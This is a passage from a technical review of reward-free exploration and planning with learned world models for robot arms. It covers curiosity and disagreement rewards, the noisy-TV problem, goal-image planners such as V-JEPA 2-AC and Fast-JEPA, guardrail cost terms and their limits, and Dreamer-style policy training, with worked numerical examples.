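Training the world model reduces its prediction error, as in the JEPA loss described earlier, while the exploration policy learns to increase that error. The policy finds situations the model predicts badly, and as the model learns them, the reward for visiting them falls, so the policy has to look for new ones.

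The robot can calculate this reward only after it has acted. Sekar and colleagues call this retrospective novelty and consider it inefficient, because the policy learns to return to situations that are no longer new.

*Learning to See through Action: Predictive Curiosity for Robots* (Zarifis, Filntisis et al., October 2026) studied the effect of rewarding robot arms for prediction error. All of its experiments were in simulation. The arms explored to train an image encoder. One group received a reward for camera images that the encoder reconstructed badly, and another received the same reward plus one for the world model's prediction error.

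Raw prediction error turned out to favour large, jerky movements. A big movement changes the image more, so its result is harder to predict, whether or not it is informative. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained a second predictor, $b$, to estimate how large the error $e_t$ usually is in a given situation $x_t$, and rewarded only the excess:

$$\bar{r}_t = \max\big(0,\ \log e_t - \log b(x_t)\big)$$

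Movements became smoother, and the encoder's reconstruction error was 14.5% lower than with the image-only reward. Against the same baseline, the error was 6.8% lower with raw prediction error as the reward and 25.9% higher with random movement.

With objects added to the scene, the arm also pushed them further. The largest displacement in a rollout averaged 17.9 cm, up from 12.2 cm. In a simulator this means better data, but on a real table the extra 5.7 cm could push a cup off the edge.

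### Disagreement between models

Plan2Explore uses the spread among several predictions as its reward, rather than the error of a single prediction. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) introduced this kind of reward, and Sekar and colleagues combined it with planning inside a world model to create Plan2Explore.

They train $K = 5$ small networks alongside the world model. Each takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the encoder's features for the next image. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so they tend to make different predictions where data are scarce. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the predictions:

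$$D(z_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k - \bar{\mu}\big)^2, \qquad \bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$. In Plan2Explore each prediction consists of 1,024 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the formula works.

Suppose five models predict how far from its starting point a cup will come to rest after a push. The robot has often pushed the cup in the middle of the table and has never pushed it near the edge. These invented predictions are in centimetres:

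| Push | Five predictions | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 10.3, 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.045 cm² |
| Near the edge | 10, 11, 12, 38, 44 | 23.0 | 275 cm² |

For the central push, the squared differences from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.18. Dividing by four gives a disagreement of 0.045. For the push near the edge, three models predict that the cup stops in time, and two predict that it falls and rolls across the floor. The squared differences are 169, 144, 121, 225 and 441, which add up to 1,100, so the disagreement is 275.

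The push near the edge earns about 6,000 times as much reward as the central push. A policy that maximises disagreement will keep choosing the edge push until the models' predictions agree. After several falls, the models might predict 41, 42, 42, 42 and 43 cm, for a disagreement of 0.5, and the policy would choose other actions. All the models would then predict that the cup will fall, so low disagreement does not show that an action is harmless.

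Because disagreement doesn't depend on the true outcome, the robot can calculate it before acting. Plan2Explore begins with a few random episodes and then repeats a cycle:

1. Train the world model and the five networks on all the data so far.
2. Train an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with disagreement as the reward.
3. Run that policy in the real environment and add what happens to the data.

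The exploration policy can learn to head for a situation several steps away that the robot has never visited. In simulated tests, this policy led to better results than a version that looked only one step beyond the existing data.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

Suppose a person at the table moves a plate 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, depending on a coin toss. The best single prediction is that the plate stays where it is on average, and the squared error of that prediction is 100 cm² every time. In general, if the outcome $y$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of model $k$ is

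$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mu_k)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu_k - m)^2$$

More data can shrink only the second term. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, remains, so a robot rewarded for prediction error could watch the plate forever and keep earning a reward of 100 cm² per coin toss. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static.

Disagreement compares the models' predictions only with one another. With enough data all five models predict the mean $m$, and the reward falls to zero even though the plate remains unpredictable. Sekar and colleagues derive this from information gain, which measures how much the next observation would reveal about the correct model parameters $w$:

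$$I(z_{t+1}; w \mid z_t, a_t) = H(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - H(z_{t+1} \mid w, z_t, a_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is what would remain if the robot had the correct parameters. Their difference is epistemic uncertainty, which the variance among the five models approximates.

This argument depends on having enough data. If each model has learned from its own 100 coin tosses, the variance among their estimates of the mean is about 1 cm², which is the outcome variance of 100 cm² divided by the 100 tosses. That is far less than 100 cm², but still about 20 times the disagreement about the central push. The robot can therefore keep seeking out noise for quite a while, even with the better formula.

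Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found a similar effect in a small grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered more of the grid than any other agent. It also kept returning to the ice, where its movements were partly random, and often slid into the lava.

### Entropy and empowerment

An entropy objective rewards the robot for spreading its visits across as many states as possible. In the version Mantiuk and colleagues use, the reward is about 0.7 for a state that accounts for half of all visits and about 4.6 for one that accounts for 1%. Counting doesn't work for camera images, which never repeat exactly, so other methods measure how far a new latent state is from the most similar ones already in memory.

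An entropy objective rewards a robot for visiting rarely seen states, regardless of how well its model predicts them. The robot would keep visiting a rarely seen corner of the table even if its model already predicted everything there perfectly. Breaking a cup would also earn a high reward, because broken cups are rare.

Empowerment rewards the robot for being in states where it can reliably bring about several clearly different outcomes. An arm next to an upright cup can push it left, push it right or lift it, so its empowerment is high. If the cup rolls under the stove, those actions no longer affect it, and the arm's empowerment falls. This gives the robot a reason to avoid some irreversible accidents even if nobody has written a cost function.

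Empowerment alone can give an agent a reason to do nothing. Mantiuk and colleagues' simplest empowerment agent stayed where it started, so it avoided the lava but learned almost nothing. Adding the information-gain reward to the empowerment reward led to more discoveries per death. The benefit was smaller when a Dreamer agent had to learn its own latent states from images. Empowerment measures control, not harm, so it wouldn't stop a robot arm from holding on to somebody's wrist.

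### Twenty-four objectives in simulation

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues compared 24 objectives to see which produce good world models, the broadest such comparison so far. Nine of the objectives are forms of curiosity, four of entropy, and eleven of what they call competency. The competency group includes empowerment and methods that reward an agent for learning skills whose effects it can tell apart.

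Keller and colleagues combined these objectives with reconstruction and with two decoder-free ways of training the latent state, one of which predicts the encoder's features for the next observation. Each agent first explored without a task. The researchers then trained policies for particular tasks inside the resulting world model and compared them with an agent that had received the task reward from the beginning.

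One set of tests used 25 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a million steps of exploration each. The agents read joint positions and similar measurements directly, and all of them used reconstruction. With many of the objectives, agents performed as well as the one trained on the task reward.

The results were much weaker in Craftax, a simple survival game about gathering materials and making tools from them. After five million steps of exploration, the best combination reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency objectives did no better than random actions. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's structure, in which one achievement depends on several earlier ones. Household chores such as making tea depend on earlier steps in this way more than walking does.

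Exploration still helped the agents learn the task later. Keller and colleagues trained the agents on Craftax with the task reward for another 500,000 steps. The agent with the best pretrained world model scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. That world model came from exploration with Never Give Up, an objective that rewards states that are new both within the current episode and over the whole of training.

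The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score. This comparison excludes the five million steps of exploration, so for a single task the reward-free approach took more steps in total. If exploration saved as many steps on other tasks, the steps saved would equal those used for exploration by about the second task.

Across the study, curiosity methods with reconstruction performed best as a group. Complicated formulas often did no better than simple ones. For example, disagreement among five models did slightly better than two more elaborate estimates of information gain. Prediction error also did well despite the noisy-TV problem, perhaps partly because the simulated control tasks have much less randomness than a kitchen with a person in it.

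One test used a simulated Franka arm in a kitchen with six possible tasks. With one objective, the arm learned a policy that always succeeded at the microwave task. Only one of the 24 objectives led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%, and none solved the hinged cabinet task. All of these experiments ran in simulation, and Keller and colleagues leave to future work whether such exploration helps a real robot. Their scores measure only task performance, so they don't penalize hitting the cabinet.

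### Getting the arm to touch things

Most of a robot's workspace is empty air. A robot can move its arm into many new joint positions there without learning anything about objects such as cups, so a curiosity reward doesn't necessarily lead it to touch them.

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) dealt with this by changing the model. Its method, CEE-US, represents the scene as a graph in which every object is a node with a position, orientation and velocity. One shared network predicts how any two objects affect each other. The intrinsic reward is again the disagreement among several such models. Since their predictions differ mostly where objects interact, the reward soon concentrates around the objects.

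A simulated arm using CEE-US was given a few blocks and began to move them repeatedly after about 11 minutes of simulated time. It was picking them up after about 40 minutes, and throwing and flipping them frequently after a little over an hour. Arms using three earlier curiosity methods still rarely touched the blocks by the end of the experiment. After about 6.5 hours of play, a planner could use the CEE-US model to stack, throw and flip blocks without further training.

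Two features of the set-up made this easier than it would be in a kitchen. The models received the exact position of every object, so no encoder could leave one out. Sancaktar and colleagues also replaced the table with a large plane so that objects could not fall off. This removed the table edge, where disagreement is highest in the worked example above.

Evidence from real robots is scarcer. Pathak and colleagues used their disagreement reward on a real arm, which learned from scratch to interact with objects. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a less encouraging result for a Franka arm above a desk with two drawers. The trajectories that disagreement ranked highest did not involve the target drawer. When people supplied 50 images showing which part of the scene mattered, the arm interacted with that drawer about ten times as often.

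The model from this guided exploration also did 20% better when a planner used it to close the drawer. The guidance took only fifty images, but it makes the exploration less task-free, because somebody has already decided that the drawer is important. He and colleagues make the related objection that curiosity rewards for robot hands encourage broad exploration but don't favour safe contact with objects, so their method starts from human play.

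### Why a model for any later task needs broad coverage

A robot that knows its task can ignore most of its surroundings, but what it learns may then be of little use for other tasks. Sekar and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then using its world model to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as badly as policies trained with a model learned from random movements. The model from Plan2Explore, which had explored without a task, was good enough to train policies for all four tasks.

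The theory of reward-free exploration explains why this flexibility requires more data. In the bounds of Jin and colleagues from the first section, the number of episodes needed grows with the number of states, $S$, when the reward is known and with $S^2$ when it is unknown.

Roughly, the extra factor $S$ arises because a learner without a reward must estimate the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states for each action, since any of them might turn out to matter. A learner that knows the reward only has to estimate how good each action's result is on average, which is a single number.

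If the state also includes whether the cup is full or empty, the number of states doubles. That doubles the experience needed for one known task but quadruples the experience needed for any possible task. Distinctions like this often matter for safety.

To cover the environment, Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns policies for reaching each state, then picks among them at random to collect data. With high probability, no policy would take an action in a significant state more than $2SAH$ times as often as that action appears there in the data, so no later policy can depend heavily on a situation that is nearly absent from the data.

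Later algorithms are more efficient but don't remove the basic cost. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, need on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

episodes, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Jin and colleagues' own algorithm needs about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, so the dependence on episode length has improved. But in an environment with a thousand states and $\delta = 0.001$, the logarithm is about 7 and $S$ is 1,000, so the requirement still grows with nearly the square of the number of states.

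Rigter and colleagues connect coverage to the accuracy of the world model itself. Regret is the reward a robot loses by following the policy that looks best in its model instead of the policy that is really best. The model can cause this loss by undervaluing the best policy or by overvaluing another one, so for a known reward only its errors along those two policies' paths matter. Before the robot has a reward, nobody knows which paths those will be. Rigter and colleagues therefore substitute the path along which the model's error is largest. For every reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1,

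$$\mathrm{regret}(R) \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,a)\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat{p}(\cdot \mid z,a),\, p(\cdot \mid z,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the learned predictor, $p$ is the correct one, and TV is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. If the environment can vary, the largest regret over all environments is at most the largest such error.

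The bound gives a reason to explore wherever the model is worst, but it is too loose to certify a robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying the average error is 39,600, while the largest possible total reward is 100, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below about 0.25%. The bound also assumes that the latent state keeps everything relevant to every reward, which is false if the encoder cannot distinguish a cup of hot tea from an empty one.

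Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, WAKER, uses the bound to guide data collection. It usually picks the simulated environments where the models disagree most, but makes a fifth of its choices at random. In one test, an agent had to sort blocks in rooms of different sizes, and its score was its average over the worst 10 of 100 rooms. WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 when the training rooms were chosen at random. Both agents used Plan2Explore inside each room. When Rigter and colleagues replaced Plan2Explore with random actions, the scores fell to 0.01 and 0.00.

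Training only in the most complex room led to a score of 0.24, because a model also has to be accurate in the easy rooms. A robot in a real home can't choose among hundreds of kitchens, but it can choose which part of one kitchen to explore next, and by the same reasoning it should choose the part it predicts worst.

"Any reward" includes rewards that nobody would use, such as one for breaking as many cups as possible in different ways. A robot that prepares for all of them needs accurate predictions about every kind of broken cup, while an ordinary household robot needs only enough examples to recognise which pushes make a cup fall. The bounds don't separate these two needs, so they don't give an estimate of how many cups the household robot would have to break.

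## Planning towards a goal with the learned model

A robot can use a trained reward-free model to reach the state shown in a goal image, a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. The robot searches for actions that the model predicts will make the scene resemble the photograph.

### From a goal image to a movement

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, describe a procedure that many later planners share:

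1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image as latent states $z_0$ and $z_g$.
2. Sample $N$ action sequences of length $T$ from a bell curve.
3. Run the world model forward for each sequence, feeding its predictions back in, to get a predicted final state $\hat{z}_T$.
4. Score each sequence by its distance from the goal, $C = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2$.
5. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest scores, and fit a new bell curve to them.
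6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
7. Execute the first action or the first few, take a new picture and start again.

Steps 2 to 6 are the cross-entropy method, a general search technique that Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s. Adding step 7 makes this model-predictive control, which means planning a short action sequence, executing its first part and then planning again.

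Suppose the goal image shows the cup 12 cm to the right of where it is now. The arm has hold of the cup's rim and can slide it in two moves. To keep the numbers small, let the latent state be just the cup's position in centimetres, and let the model predict that the cup moves exactly as far as the gripper. The first round samples six plans, with positive numbers for moves to the right:

| Plan | First move | Second move | Predicted end | Score |
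|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 4 | −5 | 289 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 10 | −6 | 4 | 64 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| E | −2 | −11 | −13 | 625 |
| F | 14 | 6 | 20 | 64 |

B and D are the best two. Their first moves average 5 cm with a standard deviation of 2, and their second moves average 7 cm with a standard deviation of 1. The second round samples around those values, and the average plan already ends at 12 cm.

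After a few rounds, the arm makes its first move, of about 5 cm. If the rim slips and the cup travels only 3 cm, the next picture shows this, and the new plan covers the remaining 9 cm. Zhou and colleagues measured in simulation how much this correction helps. When their planner executed a whole plan without looking again, it succeeded in 80% of trials in a maze and 74% in a task with a wall and a door. Replanning raised these rates to 98% and 96%.

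### V-JEPA 2-AC on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues ran this kind of planner with the V-JEPA 2-AC model on Franka arms in two laboratories. Neither laboratory appears in the training data, and the researchers collected no new data there. Each arm had one ordinary, uncalibrated camera.

V-JEPA 2-AC was compared with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot recordings to output actions directly. Octo received further training on the whole dataset from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours came. Each figure below is the average success rate over ten trials in each laboratory.

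| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Placing a cup succeeded more often than merely grasping one, but the difference is only three trials out of 20 and could be chance. The pick-and-place trials also had the two intermediate goal images mentioned in the first section.

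To grasp the cup, the arm had to put one finger inside it and close on the rim, so a small error made it miss the rim. The arm could grasp the box in more ways, but it had to open the gripper wide enough. These success rates count a gripper that closes on air the same as one that knocks the cup over, and that difference would matter a lot in a kitchen.

The model's distance estimates were also rough. In one reaching test, the correct action was to move 10 cm, but the planner's score was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. Replanning made up for this, and the gripper ended within 4 cm of its target in the reaching tests.

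The second comparison was with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator that Assran and colleagues trained to respond to the arm's actions. Both models planned a single step ahead, using ten rounds of the cross-entropy method on the same type of graphics processor. Cosmos took four minutes per action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. In the one laboratory where the team compared the models, Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task.

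Even 16 seconds of planning per step is slow near people. A pick-and-place trial had 18 steps, so the arm stood still for almost five minutes in total while it planned. During any of those pauses, someone could move the cup or rest a hand beside it, and the arm would then act on an outdated picture.

Assran and colleagues limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model predicted them less well. This also limits how far the arm can move before the planner receives a new image. The planner had no other such limit, and its objective was only the distance to the goal image.

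The accuracy of V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also depended on the position of the camera. The model receives commands such as "10 cm to the left", measured from the robot's base, and has to infer that direction from the picture. Often the base was out of view, which left the direction ambiguous and made the predictions worse. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. If somebody bumped the camera afterwards, the planner could choose a movement that went towards a person when the model had predicted it would go away from them.

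### Faster planners

DINO-WM, from November 2024, was the forerunner of much of this work. Its frozen image encoder, DINOv2, describes each small patch of the image separately, and only the predictor learns from the robot's recordings. On PushT, a simulated block-pushing task, it succeeded in 90% of trials. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch descriptions with a single summary of the whole image, success fell to 44%.

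PushT success rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500. In a related test with block shapes the model had never seen, success was only 34%. Planning took 53 seconds.

In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described such planners' performance as promising but limited. Later that year, researchers made them much faster and more successful, mainly by changing where the search begins. The cross-entropy method usually starts from random movements, most of which are useless. The newer planners start from a sensible plan generated by a network trained on recorded behaviour, then use the world model to improve it.

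*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy together in a model with about 17 million parameters. During planning, the policy proposes a few actions, the world model predicts where they lead, and the policy proposes the next actions from there. The planner then uses gradient descent to adjust the actions in each candidate plan so that the predicted end state is closer to the goal. A small penalty keeps the adjusted plan near the policy's proposal.

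On simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPA planners to 89.7%. LeWAM also produced about 52 plans per second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel. (*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC* is about a different model from the same month that is also called LeWAM. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that planning with that model is still slow.)

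Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM with planning only in simulation. On a physical robot, they ran the policy directly, and it succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established method that learns from demonstrations. They also say that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms.

*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. Like Gao and Xu's model, it predicts the result of a whole action sequence in one go. Across four simulated tasks, it averaged 96.5% success and took about 11 milliseconds per plan, compared with 82.4% and 730 milliseconds for LeWorldModel.

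Most of this success comes from the proposals. Fast-JEPA still succeeded 93.8% of the time with proposals but no search, compared with 68.2% with search but no proposals. Relying on the proposals may be good for safety, because a plan that starts from recorded behaviour is more likely to stay where the model has data. But the planner also copies more of its behaviour from the recordings, including any flaws in them.

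Speed makes the biggest difference when the scene changes. Zhang and colleagues built tests in which targets or doorways move during the task, and ran them on models trained only on the original tasks. Average success was 73.8% for Fast-JEPA and 1.8% for LeWorldModel. When they imposed delays of up to 800 milliseconds between seeing and acting, Fast-JEPA's success dropped sharply on two of the four tasks.

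A hand moving at one metre per second travels about 1 cm while Fast-JEPA plans, 73 cm while LeWorldModel plans, and 16 metres while V-JEPA 2-AC plans. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because V-JEPA 2-AC is a far larger model and worked with real camera images. But a planner needs roughly Fast-JEPA's speed to react to a hand moving this fast.

### Why distant goals remain hard

The goal in these tests is usually close. LeWAM's planning tests mostly used a goal image from 25 steps later in a recording. When Fu and colleagues used an image from 100 steps later, LeWAM's average success over four tasks was only 46.2%, though this was far above LeWorldModel's 10.9%.

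Assran and colleagues say that planning many steps ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up over the rollout and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If an arm has ten possible moves at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

Planning a single step ahead avoids both problems but makes the robot greedy. Suppose the goal image shows the cup in the sink with the gripper above it. The arm could make the scene look more like the image by going straight to the sink and leaving the cup behind. Intermediate images prevent this because the robot must first match one that shows the gripper holding the cup.

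Distance in latent space is also a poor measure of how much work remains. In a small example, *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines on unseen episodes. Planning without rewards moved Mario to within two pixels of one nearby image goal and five pixels of another.

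With a more distant goal, Mario often failed to clear the first big obstacle, which required a jump. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game but not how to make progress through it. A position just in front of a pipe may look much like one just behind it, and the score doesn't account for the jump between them. A robot at the kitchen table has the same problem when the cup it needs is behind a closed cupboard door.

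One proposed solution is to plan at several levels. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who proposed the JEPA approach, describes lower levels that make detailed short-term predictions and higher levels that predict further ahead by leaving out detail. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) says that V-JEPA 2 predicts at only one time scale, and lists hierarchical models as future work. Another option is to plan over whole skills, such as "grasp the cup", so that a long task takes only a few steps.

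Leaving out detail makes long plans possible, but the omitted detail can include hazards. A high-level plan to "fetch the cup, then rinse it" might not represent a person's hand, so some lower level would have to detect the hand and be able to override the plan.

### Safety as an extra cost

In the slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) proposes building safety into the planner. The planner's objective has two parts: a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and "guardrail" objectives, fixed terms that ensure safety. The robot looks for the action sequence that minimises the total. LeCun argues that such a system would be safe by design, and contrasts this with fine-tuning a finished model to behave well.

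A simple version of the total is

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(\hat{z}_t)$$

where $g$ is a cost function that is high for dangerous states and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The sum covers every predicted state, as LeCun's slides specify, while the task term depends only on the last one.

The worked example needs such a term. Suppose the table ends 14 cm to the right of the cup's starting point, and the search finds a plan to move the cup 18 cm right and then 6 cm back. The predicted final position is 12 cm, so the task score is 0, better than any plan listed above. A model trained without examples of a cup falling could well predict that the cup slides over the edge and returns. With a penalty of 100 for any predicted position beyond 13 cm, this plan scores 100 and the search rejects it.

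If the penalty were only 5, the plan would score 5 and still beat B, the best plan in the table, which scores 9, so the search would move towards the edge. Success at the task can offset harm here unless the penalty is large enough, whereas in the constrained formulation from the first section it never can. According to Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, another module in LeCun's architecture sets up the cost for each new task, so keeping the guardrails fixed would also require preventing that module from changing them.

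Even with a good penalty, the method works only if the latent state represents the hazard and the prediction is right.

**Representing the hazard.** The guardrail term takes the latent state as input, so it can't penalise a hazard that the encoder left out, such as the heat of the tea or the wax in the earlier examples. According to *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), the paper's JEPA encoder keeps only what affects the next state, and the temperature of tea hardly affects where the cup goes next.

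Somebody also has to build $g$. In the example, the latent state was a position in centimetres, so a person could write the rule by hand. V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state for one frame has 360,448 numbers, and none of them is labelled as the distance to the edge. In practice, $g$ would probably be another trained network, which needs labelled examples of dangerous states. Reward-free training doesn't supply those labels, so producing them would use up some of the human effort it saves.

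**Predicting correctly.** Suppose the arm follows the plan of 5 cm and then 7 cm, but the table is wet and the cup slides 3 cm further than predicted on every move. After the first move, the cup is at 8 cm. The planner replans from there and chooses a 4 cm move, which the model predicts will end at 12 cm with a safety cost of zero. The cup actually reaches 15 cm and falls off. Replanning corrected the first error, but it can't correct the last one because the cup has already fallen.

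A wider margin would have prevented this. To allow for errors of 3 cm, the limit would have to be 11 cm from the start instead of 13. But the goal is at 12 cm, so the robot couldn't reach it. Only better predictions would let the robot reach the goal safely.

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) address both conditions for the task of parking a car or a tractor-trailer. They note that latent predictions don't directly establish whether a robot will respect physical constraints, so they train additional models that turn imagined rollouts into physical motion and identify unsafe areas from the current image. They add a margin around each predicted motion, based on how wrong earlier predictions were. Success rates in their three test settings were 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0%, and they observed no violations. The result is encouraging, but the main hazards in parking are shapes that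 a camera can see, which is less true at the kitchen table.

Plans are harder to score when the future is uncertain. In LeCun's slides, the planner can consider several possible futures and plan for either the average or the worst. Suppose the person has a 2% chance of reaching across the arm's shortest path, and a collision has a penalty of 100. The average penalty is 2, so the planner will take the shortest path if the detour adds more than 2 to the task score. Planning for the worst case rules out that path, but it also rules out every other path if a hand could appear anywhere.

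Faster planning can also make the guardrails less effective. Fast-JEPA saves time by predicting only the final state of each candidate plan, so a guardrail has no intermediate states to check. In the example, it would miss a plan that slides the cup over the edge and back. Fixing this would take little extra time. When Zhang and colleagues made Fast-JEPA predict every intermediate state, planning took about 21 milliseconds instead of 11, with almost the same success rate. V-JEPA 2-AC has a related gap because it plans one step at a time. A penalty on predicted states would apply to the end of a 13 cm movement but not the middle.

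There is also some evidence that relying more on a world model's predictions does not steadily improve safety, though it comes from agents built on large language models, not latent planners for robots. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the benefit varied between models and environments, and the checks sometimes prevented the agents from completing their tasks. For a robot, a search over thousands of plans also tends to find those whose danger the model underestimates, as a later section discusses.

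Guardrail terms need no task reward, so a robot could also use them while it explores, with an intrinsic reward in place of the goal image. However, they are least reliable during exploration. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes curiosity as taking an action because its predicted outcome is uncertain, as when babies throw toys from a highchair to watch them fall. A robot that dropped cups out of curiosity would have to use the same uncertain predictions to judge which cups were safe to drop.

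## Training a policy inside the model

V-JEPA 2-AC's planner is slow because it has to search afresh for every action. A policy trained beforehand inside the world model can turn each observation directly into an action. This training doesn't damage real objects, but an error in the predictions or the reward can teach the policy harmful behaviour.

### The actor and the critic

Many of these methods follow Dreamer and train two networks together. The actor, $\pi(a \mid z)$, is the policy. The critic, $v(z)$, estimates how much reward the actor will collect from a latent state onwards. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, train them in a loop:

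1. Take moments from the robot's recordings and encode them as latent states.
2. From each one, let the actor choose actions and the world model predict what follows, for 16 steps.
3. Give every imagined state a reward.
4. Adjust the critic to predict these rewards better, and the actor to earn more of them.

The rollouts stay in latent space, with no images to generate, so one graphics processor can handle batches of about 16,000.

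Sixteen steps may cover very little time. For a robot dog that receives 20 commands a second, they cover 0.8 seconds. The critic makes up for this by estimating the rewards that would come later. The training target combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\big], \qquad V_H = v(z_H)$$

Here $H$ is the last imagined step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state.

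Suppose an arm gets a reward of 1 for putting a cup in the sink, and an imagined rollout has three states. The critic's estimates are 0.3 with the gripper above the cup, 0.4 with the fingers around it and 0.8 with the cup off the table. The rollout includes no reward because the cup hasn't reached the sink. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target for the last two states is 0.8, and the target for the first is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. This is 0.3 above the critic's estimate for the first state, so training raises that estimate and makes the actor more likely to grasp the cup this way.

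The actor's loss puts this into a formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \Big[ \ln \pi(a_t \mid z_t)\; \mathrm{sg}\big(V_t - v(z_t)\big) + \eta\, \mathrm{Ent}[\pi(\cdot \mid z_t)] \Big]$$

The first term makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher return than the critic predicted. The second, with a small weight $\eta$, rewards entropy to keep the actor from settling on one action too early. Wu and colleagues use this version when the robot chooses from a list of actions. For continuous movements, they send gradients back through the world model to compute how a small change in the movement would change the return.

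These methods don't use the actor's training gradients to update the world model. Otherwise, training could raise the imagined rewards by making the model's predictions too optimistic, without improving the actor's behaviour.

Researchers also must choose how long to make the rollouts. *DexWAC* (2026), a model for dexterous manipulation, starts every rollout from a real observation and keeps it short because prediction errors build up. But *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports better policies from longer rollouts within the range it tested. If the only reward is for finishing the task, a short rollout may end before reaching that reward. Some methods also subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, or train the actor to keep a predicted safety cost low.

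### What learning cost four real robots

Wu and colleagues ran their loop on four physical robots, without a simulator. The robots received task rewards from the start, so their training wasn't reward-free, but the experiment indicates how much real experience this kind of learning takes.

The robot dog, a Unitree A1, started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and walked after roughly an hour. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm without a world model, learned only to roll over with the same amount of training. Wu and colleagues then pushed the dog with a large pole, and within another 10 minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

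Much of the result depended on the task reward, which was the sum of five hand-written terms for being upright, the position of the hips, shoulders and knees, and moving forward. Each term counted only while the robot scored at least 0.7 on the previous ones, so the reward guided it through the task in order.

During training, a filter removed rapid changes from the motor commands to protect the motors, and a person moved the robot dog whenever it reached the end of the training area. Falls were acceptable because the dog could get up without help. At 20 commands a second, it took 72,000 actions in an hour.

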